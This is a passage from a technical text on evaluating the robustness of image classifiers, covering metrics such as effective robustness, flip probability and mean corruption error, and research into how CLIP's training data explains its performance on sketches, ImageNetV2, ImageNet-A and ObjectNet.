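The fit determines w and b, and expit is the inverse of logit. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The main reason for using this scale is empirical, since *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that the linear trends are more precise on it or on the similar probit scale.

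Suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. Model A has odds of 4 to 1 on the standard test, so the baseline predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%. It actually scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. Model B has odds of 9 to 1, so the baseline predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. It scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points. A different baseline would change these numbers, but A would still score higher than B as long as the baseline rose by more than one point between 80% and 90% standard accuracy. The network with the kitchen photographs would score +7.3 despite its 6-point drop, so a drop of that size can be a good result.

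Effective robustness can also reward a bad trade. If f′ is the network that results from applying some robustness treatment to f, its relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A treatment might lower an ordinary network's accuracy from 80% to 60% on the standard test and from 66.7% to 55% on the shifted one. The baseline for a network at 60% on the standard test is 42.9% on the shifted one, so effective robustness rises from zero to +12.1 points. Relative robustness is −11.7 points, and the treated network makes more errors on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful treatment to score above zero on both measures.

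Ordinary networks scatter around the line, so a small positive ρ may be noise. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) counts an improvement as significant only if τ is positive and the treated network is more than one standard deviation above the line on the logit scale. This is still lenient, because if the scatter is roughly normal, about one ordinary network in six would pass the standard-deviation condition by luck.

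### When the baseline breaks down

The baseline is only meaningful if the networks learned from the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues compared 36 networks trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images. Their shifted test was ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of ImageNet's test set. The YFCC networks looked more robust when the standard test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when it was held-out YFCC images.

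Both results have the same explanation. A network does worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the network exceeds. With the invented baseline above, an ordinary network scores 80% on ImageNet and 66.7% on the shifted test. A network trained on other data might also score 66.7% on the shifted test but only 70% on ImageNet. The baseline would predict 53.8% for it on the shifted test, giving it an effective robustness of +12.8 points even though it does no better on that test than the ordinary network.

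Shi and colleagues' solution is to use two standard tests, one for each training set:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two standard tests, and the baseline is a plane rather than a line. The researchers fitted this plane to networks trained on either dataset or on mixtures of both. For 107 networks trained on ImageNet, on the web-scraped dataset LAION or on a mixture, the average error in predicting accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 9.23 points to 1.32. Across four shifted tests, the average effective robustness of the LAION networks fell from 5.96 points to zero.

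A score of zero here means that the two standard accuracies together predict the shifted accuracy, not that training on LAION made no difference. A LAION network may still recognise far more sketches than an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the baseline already accounts for this advantage through the LAION network's accuracy on LAION-like images. The method also requires knowing what every network was trained on, which rules out models with private training data.

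Sometimes no single line fits, even when the training data are the same. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that some shifts produce precise trends, while others produce trends only for certain groups of models or none at all. Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines for ImageNet-A, where accuracy stays near chance up to ResNet-50 and then climbs steeply. On other tests, the share of variation that the line explained, r², was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, but 0.83 for one set of video frames. An effective robustness score should be reported with r², because a deviation from a badly fitting line means little.

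### Scores for paired tests

With reference images, researchers can follow each image through the change. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified originals that the network gets wrong afterwards:

ASR = (images right before and wrong after) / (images right before).

In the invented example, the score is 90 / 800, or 11.25%. Despite its name, it also works for changes that nobody designed to fool a network, such as fog.

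If a test set's references are missing, one can estimate the rate from two accuracies, as (acc₁ − acc₂) / acc₁. In the example this gives 6 / 80, or 7.5%, which is a third too low because the 30 gains cancel out 30 of the losses. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) checked this estimate in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using 36 models and 19 kinds of change for which they had both versions of every image. The estimate was too low by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93.

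Zimmerli and colleagues argue that the shortcut still ranks models consistently. That is plausible for models with very different scores, but an error that varies by about two points from case to case could easily reverse a close ranking. The shortcut may also favour weak models, since they get more originals wrong and so have more images that they could get right only in the altered version.

The attack success rate leaves out the originals that the network got wrong, but it doesn't fully remove the influence of general accuracy either. In an earlier study discussed by Taori and colleagues, Gu and colleagues counted how often networks classified nearby video frames correctly after getting a chosen frame right. This score had a correlation of nearly 0.95 with accuracy on pictures with altered colours. Taori and colleagues corrected for standard accuracy in their own data and found correlations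 between 0.1 and 0.5. Part of the difference may come from more careful cleaning of the videos. But a more accurate network is also more likely to get the next frame right, so general accuracy can make two kinds of robustness look related.

ImageNet-P's score, the flip probability, ignores correctness altogether. It is the share of comparisons in which the network's top answer changes. For m sequences of n frames each, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* defines it as

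FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)].

Here xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, and 1[…] equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. For noise sequences, each frame is compared with the clean first frame, because the noisy frames have no natural order.

Each pair of images in the invented example is a sequence of two frames. The 120 images that the network got right once and wrong once all count as flips. So do any of the 170 images it got wrong both times but with different labels, such as a salamander it called first a lizard and then a shoe. If there were 50 of these, the flip probability would be 17%. This score matches the definition of over-sensitivity most closely, because it also counts unjustified changes from one wrong answer to another.

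The flip probability requires no labels, which makes it useful after deployment, when nobody knows the correct answers. But a network that gave every picture the same label would have a flip probability of zero, so the score should always appear next to accuracy.

Accuracy and prediction consistency can rank networks differently. Prediction consistency is the share of images that keep their predicted label after a change, which would be 83% in the invented example. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured both and found that, on noisy pictures, a vision transformer was more accurate than an adversarially trained ConvNeXt network but less consistent.

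### Worst-case accuracy

One altered copy per original may miss a weakness that another copy would expose. Worst-case accuracy is the share of originals for which the network classifies every tested version correctly:

WCA = (1 / N) · Σᵢ minⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) = yᵢ].

N is the number of originals, yᵢ is the correct label of original i, and j runs over its k versions. One error among the k versions makes the minimum zero. In the invented example, worst-case accuracy is 71% if the original counts as one of the versions, because the network got both the original and the altered copy right for 710 images. It is 74% if only the altered copy counts. Researchers should state whether they count the original.

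Another common mistake is to compare worst-case scores taken over different numbers of versions. Adding versions can lower the score but never raise it. If a network had an independent 10% chance of failing on each version, its worst-case accuracy would be 90% with one version, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Real failures are not independent, so the score usually falls more slowly, but nobody can predict how much more slowly.

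Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe two ways of choosing the versions. Worst-of-k draws k random rotations and shifts and keeps the one on which the network does worst. A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values. Their grid had 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees and five shifts in each direction, or 775 versions per image. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%. (A picture tilted by 30 degrees is easy to tell from an upright one, so part of this fall lies outside robustness in the narrow sense.)

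A finer grid would lower the score further, but probably not by much. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that checking 7,500 transformations reduced accuracy only slightly compared with a coarser grid. Increasing k until the score stops changing is a good way to justify the choice of k. Searching for the worst version by following the network's gradients works well for pixel changes, but Engstrom and colleagues found that this search often gets stuck on rotations and shifts, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

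Worst-case accuracy also mixes instability with general weakness, because a network that gets most originals wrong will have a low score however stable it is. *DynaMath* (2024), a test of mathematical questions with pictures, has 501 questions in ten variants each. It reports average accuracy over all variants, worst-case accuracy and the ratio between them. In the invented example, average accuracy over both versions is 77%, so worst-case accuracy is 92% of the average. (The video score pm-k, which takes the worst frame near a chosen one, is another worst-case accuracy.)

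### Averaging over corruptions

ImageNet-C has references, but its standard score makes no use of them. The corruption error for corruption c adds up a network's error rates E at the five severity levels s and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, the 2012 network:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. Because the formula uses only error rates, losses and gains cancel out, as they do in plain accuracy.

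Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to make easy and hard corruptions comparable. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet error rates from 56% for brightness to 92% for impulse noise (random black and white specks). If the 26% error in the invented example were an average over the five brightness levels, the corruption error would be 46%, whereas for impulse noise it would be 28%. This seems fair, since a 26% error is more impressive where AlexNet fails almost completely. But it also ties the score to the weaknesses of one old network. If a corruption happened to raise AlexNet's error more than that of other networks, they would all look good on it.

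A variant, the relative mCE, first subtracts the error rate on clean images from every error rate, for both networks. It measures how much a network's accuracy declines, and it can reverse the ranking. ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, which is worse than AlexNet. But AlexNet was wrong on 43.5% of clean images, so its error could rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's could rise by 76. Combining the published figures gives an average rise of about 35 points for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. The relative mCE therefore has the same defect as the plain accuracy gap, and a fitted baseline would better show whether ResNet-50 declined more than expected.

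Averaging is also a problem because the severity levels cover each corruption unevenly. Shen and colleagues measured visible change using Visual Information Fidelity, on a scale from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (no visual information left). They divided the scale into 40 equal steps and counted how many contained at least 20 of ImageNet-C's images. For the nine corruptions they checked, those steps covered between 33% and 59% of the scale. Almost no images with Gaussian noise fell below 0.5, so ImageNet-C's "noise" score mostly measures performance on heavy noise.

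The uneven coverage affected rankings. The networks NoisyMix and NoisyMix-new had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but NoisyMix-new did better over the full scale. Another pair swapped ranks. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a smooth curve of accuracy against visible change and taking the area under it, which gives every degree of change the same weight. Their formula for measuring change doesn't work for rotations and other movements.

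Covering the scale evenly is still the wrong aim for a robustness benchmark in the narrow sense, because it gives half of the weight to the upper half of the scale, where the pictures are hardly "nearly identical" to their originals. The remedy is to stop the curve at the chosen cut-off for closeness and report the area under the curve up to that point separately.

Another approach is to match the levels by difficulty. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) adjusts six artificial distortions so that accuracy falls gradually from near-perfect to chance, which either people or a standard vision transformer reach at the highest level. This separates models' scores well and makes averages easier to compare. But where the highest level was based on the transformer, it reflects what was hard for one network, and a network can fail on pictures that people find easy.

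### Confidence intervals

Without a confidence interval, a difference between scores that is due to chance can look real. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 74% extends about 2.7 points either way. If the standard and shifted tests contain different images, the gap between their accuracies includes the uncertainty of both, and a gap of 6 points has an interval from 2.3 to 9.7.

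Pairing makes the same gap more precise, because the difficulty of each image affects both results. If b images are lost and c are gained out of n, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 90, c = 30 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.08 points, and the interval runs from 3.9 to 8.1. Discarding the references therefore makes the estimate less precise, as well as hiding the gains. The attack success rate of 11.25% has an interval from about 9.1% to 13.4%, which excludes the shortcut's 7.5%.

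Intervals come out too narrow when researchers treat many versions of one original as independent evidence. *ASyMOB* (2025), a test of symbolic mathematics, has 35,368 variants of just 100 questions. Treating the variants as independent gives 95% intervals of about 0.5%. Allowing for their shared origins gives about 2.4%, equivalent to having roughly 1,440 independent questions. ImageNet-C's 3.75 million pictures likewise come from 50,000 originals. To get a sound interval for its scores, researchers can resample the originals at random many times, keeping all 75 versions of each, and recompute the score each time.

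Effective robustness has another source of error because its baseline is an estimate. Taori and colleagues refitted their line 1,000 times, each time to a random sample of the standard networks in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The spread of these lines gives a 95% band around the baseline. A network whose own interval overlaps the band may not be unusually robust.

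## Testing whether missing data explains a low score

If missing data explains a low score, supplying the data should raise it. Researchers can check this by training two networks with the same design, training procedure and number of images, but including the supposedly missing images in only one of the training sets. If the explanation is right, the network trained on those images should do much better on the test with the low score, and the two networks should do about equally well on a standard test. Researchers can also remove the images from a large training set that already contains them, which is often easier because they don't have to collect new ones.

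Either way, someone has to say exactly which images are missing. If a network fails on a sketch of a dog, its training set could have fallen short in three ways:

- It contained no near-copy of the sketch, such as the same drawing from another website.
- It contained no sketches at all. Researchers call a broad kind of image, such as sketches or photographs, a domain.
- It contained too little variety. A network trained on photographs, paintings and clip art might cope with its first sketch, while one trained only on photographs might not.

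A training set can also be too small. This is a separate problem from lacking certain kinds of image, because a set can double in size without gaining any new kind.

### A gap with no obvious shortage

ImageNetV2 is hard to explain in any of these ways, because its makers tried to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps used to build ImageNet's validation set. They took photographs from Flickr that had been uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers then looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class, as they had for ImageNet. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers chose ten images per class so that workers had picked the new images about as often as ImageNet's own (73% of the time, compared with 71%), and removed wrongly labelled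 images by hand.

Average top-1 accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the new images, and the best network fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point. Another suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old images over years of competition. In that case, the latest networks should have gained little on the new images. But each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of networks hardly changed. (A form of overfitting that costs every network the same amount would not show up in this comparison.)

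The drop must therefore come from some difference between the two sets of images, which can be very slight. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. Accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original set when they used images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher when they used the ten most frequently picked images in each class. All three versions have the same source, classes and labelling procedure, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points across them, roughly the whole range among the convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

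It is hard to say what kind of training image would have prevented this drop. The researchers suggest that the new images may show smaller objects, odd poses or more photographic filters, but did not establish any of these. They also ran follow-up experiments on ImageNetV2 and a similar replica of CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset. These included training on part of the new images, and none explained the size of the drop.

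They offer a simple model in which the new images are just harder. Each image has a difficulty τ and each network has a skill s, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

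With σ = 1, raising the mean difficulty by half a unit lowers an accuracy of 80% to 69% and one of 60% to 46%. Every network's accuracy drops and the ranking stays the same, much as on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues warn that they do not mean the model as the true explanation. The observed pattern can arise without a new kind of image, but the model does not specify what makes an image difficult.

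### Five people who hardly noticed the difference

Faulty labels are another possible cause. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a laptop and a mouse, and a network that answers "laptop" is marked wrong. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had three people review the 182,597 different answers that 72 networks gave on 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The reviewers accepted any answer that correctly named something in the picture. About 18% of the ImageNet validation images had more than one correct label. With the corrected labels, the networks still scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

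Five of the researchers then took the test themselves. They practised on ImageNet validation images that were not part of the test, wrote a guide to the confusing classes, and labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in shuffled order. Each person's scores on the two sets differed by at most one percentage point. The lowest scorer of the five got 91.9% on ImageNet, while the best network got 95.5%. On ImageNetV2, the same person got 91.1% and the network got 89.6%.

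The sample is small and unusual. It consists of five co-authors of a paper, three of whom had reviewed the test images months earlier. But the other two had never seen the images, and they did better than the best network on both sets. With 1,000 images per set, each person's accuracy gap between the sets is uncertain by about two points either way, so a drop as large as the networks' would still be detectable.

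The new images are therefore not harder for everyone. Missing data could still explain the networks' drop in score, because people have seen far more of the world than ImageNet contains. But the best network in the comparison had trained on a billion Instagram pictures and still lost 5.9 points, so if missing data is the cause, those extra pictures did not include enough of the right ones.

The way the researchers selected the images may also have contributed. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) reports that later work by Engstrom and colleagues attributes the drop to a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was collected. Such a bias would make the two sets less alike than their matching procedures suggest, but it would not explain why the difference affects networks and hardly affects people.

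### More of the same images

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity by training networks on subsets of ImageNet. In one experiment they used 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the training images. In another they used 500, 250 and 125 of the 1,000 classes, and tested every network on the 125 classes that all of them shared. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness (accuracy on the shifted test beyond what standard accuracy predicts) did not change, at least on ImageNetV2, the only shifted test for which they report varying the number of images per class.

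Accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 therefore fell together, in the usual proportion. A network trained on few images does badly on ImageNetV2, and training it on more would improve its accuracy on both tests. A shortage of images can therefore explain a low score on ImageNetV2 without explaining why it is lower than the score on ImageNet.

Taori and colleagues point out two limits of this experiment. They removed images or classes at random, so the smaller sets had the same mixture of images as the full one. They also tested no dataset larger than ImageNet, and extra data might reduce the gap only once accuracy on the standard test is close to its maximum.

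Larger training sets give mixed results. A network trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Another network, trained on the same collection with a different design and method, reduced the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, the effective robustness of networks trained on extra data reached 29.1 points, though some gained far less. The same sort of extra data can therefore be almost useless on one shifted test and very useful on another, which suggests that quantity isn't what matters.

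Djolonga and colleagues found a larger benefit from more data. They pre-trained a large network on between 1 million and 13 million images from ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection with many more classes, and then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 classes. Errors on the shifted tests fell by 20–30% in most cases when they moved from the smallest set and a short training run to the full set and a run ten times as long. They report that scale helped much more on the shifted tests than on ImageNet itself.

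That result is closer to Taori and colleagues' than it looks. Part of the cut in errors comes from the network becoming better in general, which does not count as effective robustness. ImageNet-21K also contains things that the 1,000-class set leaves out, so the starting point was already a more varied sample. The 20–30% cut also includes the effect of longer training. The experiment is good evidence that large-scale training helps, but weaker evidence about which property of the data is responsible.

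### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to reduce these gaps substantially. It was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a second network does the same for text. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds a phrase for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the picture's. CLIP lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while ordinary networks lost about 12.

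CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the contrastive training method, which teaches the model to represent matching pairs similarly and other pairs differently.

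To isolate the effect of the captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one network on these images and captions with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The two networks fell on roughly the same line, so the captions added no robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

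Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing nearly all the language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the collection of captioned Flickr images, are more robust than ImageNet networks. The researchers trained a network on the YFCC images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class, using only the class name as a label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

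The remaining candidate causes did not explain the robustness either. In over a hundred trials with different phrases, effective robustness sometimes rose, but only because accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues used the subsampling experiments to rule out the size of the training set. That left the training distribution, which they describe as more diverse than ImageNet's.

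This is good evidence that the images matter more than the captions or the training method. It is weaker evidence that diversity matters, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and nobody varied diversity alone. Using ImageNet as the standard test also somewhat favours the conclusion, because it makes YFCC networks look more robust, as Shi and colleagues found. Most importantly, "the training distribution" covers near-copies, whole domains and variety, so the result narrows the possible explanations but doesn't identify what ImageNet lacked.

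### Removing the near-copies

A training set of 400 million web images may well contain the test images or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in LAION-400M, the public dataset used to train the open version of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

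They measured similarity with the image network of an existing CLIP model. If e(x) is the embedding of image x, the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

s(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖).

It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and is lower for images that differ in content or style. The similarity of a test image t to a whole training set D is that of its nearest neighbour in the set:

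s(t, D) = max s(t, x) over all x in D.

Similarity to the nearest neighbour in the training data predicts CLIP's success well. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when they had a duplicate in the training data. But this correlation could have another cause, since common objects drawn in a common style may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close neighbour.

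To test for cause and effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from a deduplicated version of LAION, which had about 200 million, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Removing the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on it much faster than removing the same number at random. Removing the least similar images did almost no harm. A model trained on a half of the data selected this way averaged 50.7% accuracy over six test sets, the same as one trained on all 200 million images. Removing the most similar images sometimes improved accuracy on two unrelated digit-reading tests, so those images were not simply the best ones for every purpose.

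These cuts were too crude to isolate near-copies, since they removed up to 150 million images. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore used ImageNet as a yardstick. They deleted a LAION image x whenever there was some test image t for which

s(t, x) > s(t, ImageNet).

Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60 to it. The researchers would then remove every LAION image with a similarity above 0.60 to that sketch. A LAION sketch of a cat at 0.55 could stay, unless it was too close to another test image. After this filtering, no test image has a closer neighbour in LAION than in ImageNet. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that each test image's nearest neighbours in the two training sets were equally close.

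For ImageNet-Sketch, this rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images barely changed, at 68.34%. A network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a network shrank from about 36 points to 31, so near-copies account for only about 15% of the original lead.

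One weakness of the measure is that it uses one CLIP model to estimate which images are similar for another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked it against a larger CLIP model and got largely the same results, though both models could miss the same similarities. They also acknowledge that the measure may have missed some close neighbours. But the score would have to fall by another 31 points to reach the ImageNet level, and a few missed near-copies are unlikely to account for that.

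The researchers concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its training data to learn more general features. They noted that they had not removed all sketches from the training set. Doing so would require a program that could recognise sketches, and a decision about whether tattoos and small drawings on real objects count as sketches.

### Removing the whole domain

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copies of individual test images in the training data from domain contamination, which is the presence of other images of the same kind. A training set with no copies of the test sketches can still contain millions of other sketches. A test on sketches then doesn't measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar kind of image.

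Images were labelled as natural, rendition or ambiguous according to their texture. An image that keeps the object's fine texture counts as natural, even if it is blurry or has a watermark, and one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Mixtures and doubtful cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, count as ambiguous. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by these rules, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

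The researchers trained several domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept the best one for photographs and the best one for renditions. They set both to answer only when confident enough to be right 98% of the time on a validation set, because letting in sketches would spoil the experiment, whereas discarding some photographs would only lose usable data. The classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions, but LAION is so large that this left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The researchers also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, some of which were contaminated, such as ImageNet-R, which contains some ordinary photographs.

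The researchers then trained three CLIP models on 57 million images each. They trained the first on the 57 million photographs, the second on the same set with 16 million of the photographs replaced by renditions, and the third on images drawn at random from LAION. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, which include five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions |
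|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random LAION images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Adding renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. The number of images, the network and the training method stayed the same, so the change in the images must be responsible. Relatively few renditions are enough, since only about 8% to 14% of the random LAION images were renditions and the model trained on those images did nearly as well. The relative loss from training only on photographs was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone did not reduce it.

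The researchers identified the missing images and added them, and the score recovered. *DAmageNet* blamed low scores on missing data without this kind of evidence. ImageNet also fits the explanation, because renditions make up only about 1% of its training images, and removing most of them made no significant difference to the networks trained on it.

The experiment did not control which objects appeared in the photographs and which in the renditions, so the second model may also have seen some test objects more often. The classifiers make mistakes, so a few renditions probably remain among the 57 million photographs, and a clean set might give a score lower than 17.81%. Still, that score is well above chance, so a model does learn something about drawings from photographs. Models that had trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

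### Why both results can be right

The two studies removed different images from the training data, so their results only appear to contradict each other. After the 2023 removal, CLIP kept most of its lead on sketches, but after the 2024 removal, it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the 2024 paper directly challenges the 2023 one. But when they ran their new classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from 2023, they found that at least 6.4% of its images, more than 11 million, were still renditions.

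So many were left because the pruning rule limits how close the nearest training image may be, but not how many images may lie just beyond that limit. If ImageNet has one picture at a similarity of 0.60 to a test sketch and LAION has ten thousand at 0.59, the rule treats the two datasets as equally far from the sketch. Something like this happened with ImageNet-Sketch. The 2023 paper counts 8.9 million LAION images within 10% of the limit, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. Pruning removed the drawings most like the test drawings from CLIP's training data, but left millions that were nearly as similar.

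The 44.78% and the 17.81% also measure different things. The first is a score on ImageNet-Sketch alone, by a model trained on more than 190 million images that included all of ImageNet. The second is an average over seven test sets with different classes, by a model trained on 57 million images. The difference between the two scores is therefore not the effect of removing the remaining renditions. The sound comparisons are within each study, between 50.21% and 44.78% and between 42.07% and 17.81%.

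Together, the studies show that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a near-copy of it, but does much worse if it has hardly seen any renditions. The measurements from 2023 are still valid, but at least for renditions, they no longer support the conclusion that scale and diversity had given CLIP features general enough to carry over to a new domain, because renditions were already in the training data.

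### One missing domain or too little variety?

The 2024 experiment removed all renditions, including paintings, clip art and cartoons as well as sketches. A low score on sketches could therefore be due to the missing sketches or to a training set with only one kind of image. To tell which, researchers have to remove only the sketches.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses this design. In one condition, CLIP trained on photographs and several other domains, but on nothing from the test domain. In others, it trained on some classes from the test domain and was tested on different ones. CLIP did better on the test images when it had trained on diverse domains than when it had trained on photographs alone or on fewer domains. Variety therefore helps even when the test domain is missing, and part of the loss in the 2024 experiment may come from a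 lack of variety in the training data.

The second design also addresses a question that the 2023 paper left open: whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. If it can, a training set needs some sketches but not a sketch of everything. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) studies new combinations differently, by testing CLIP only on combinations of concepts that never occur together in its training data. It finds that CLIP does better when the individual concepts are more common in that data. A low score on a new combination may therefore reflect too few examples of the individual concepts, even if nobody expected the training set to contain the combination itself.

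*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises a more practical objection. It accepts that domain contamination is a problem but argues that the earlier studies do not offer a workable way to test CLIP after specific knowledge is removed. Training from scratch takes a lot of computation. The 2024 study used about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train about 28 CLIP models. Removing knowledge from a finished model would take less, but it answers a slightly different question, because a model that can no longer classify sketches may still keep features it learned from them. Training from scratch is the cleaner way to find out what caused a low score, since a model that never saw a sketch has no such features.

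### ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch best support the missing-data explanation. The explanation fits ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the two sets of new photographs in *DAmageNet*'s comparison, much less well.

Near-copies in the training data explain almost none of the accuracy on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 5 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A and of none in ObjectNet. The 2023 study removed every LAION image that was closer to ImageNet-A than ImageNet is. This took out only 138,852 images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 23.33% to 22.99%. Doing the same for ObjectNet took out 266,025 images and lowered accuracy on ObjectNet from 43.99% to 43.73%. Even these small losses may be due to chance, since accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 43.99% to 45.33% when the study instead removed images close to ImageNetV2.

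A missing domain doesn't explain the scores either. Both sets consist of photographs, and ImageNet has many of those. In the 2024 study, CLIP models trained only on photographs did about as well on the photographic test sets, including these two, as models trained on equally large random samples of LAION. The renditions that made such a difference to scores on the sketches helped little here. For ImageNet-A, the experiment is hard even to set up, because its photographs share no style or subject that a classifier could pick out.

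The training data do matter, however. CLIP trained on the 200 million LAION images scored 21.7% on ImageNet-A and 44.8% on ObjectNet. ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, scored 4.5% and 36.6%, although it was 15 points better on ordinary ImageNet images. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-101, which probably shares many mistakes with the closely related network used to filter the photographs. Two CLIP models of the same design make a better comparison, since each trained on about 400 million images and their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same. OpenAI's model scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A and the LAION model scored 21.6%, but on ImageNet-Sketch OpenAI's model scored 42.3% and the LAION model 49.4%. Something in OpenAI's private training data probably helps with the photographs in ImageNet-A, but nobody outside the company can remove parts of the data to find out what.

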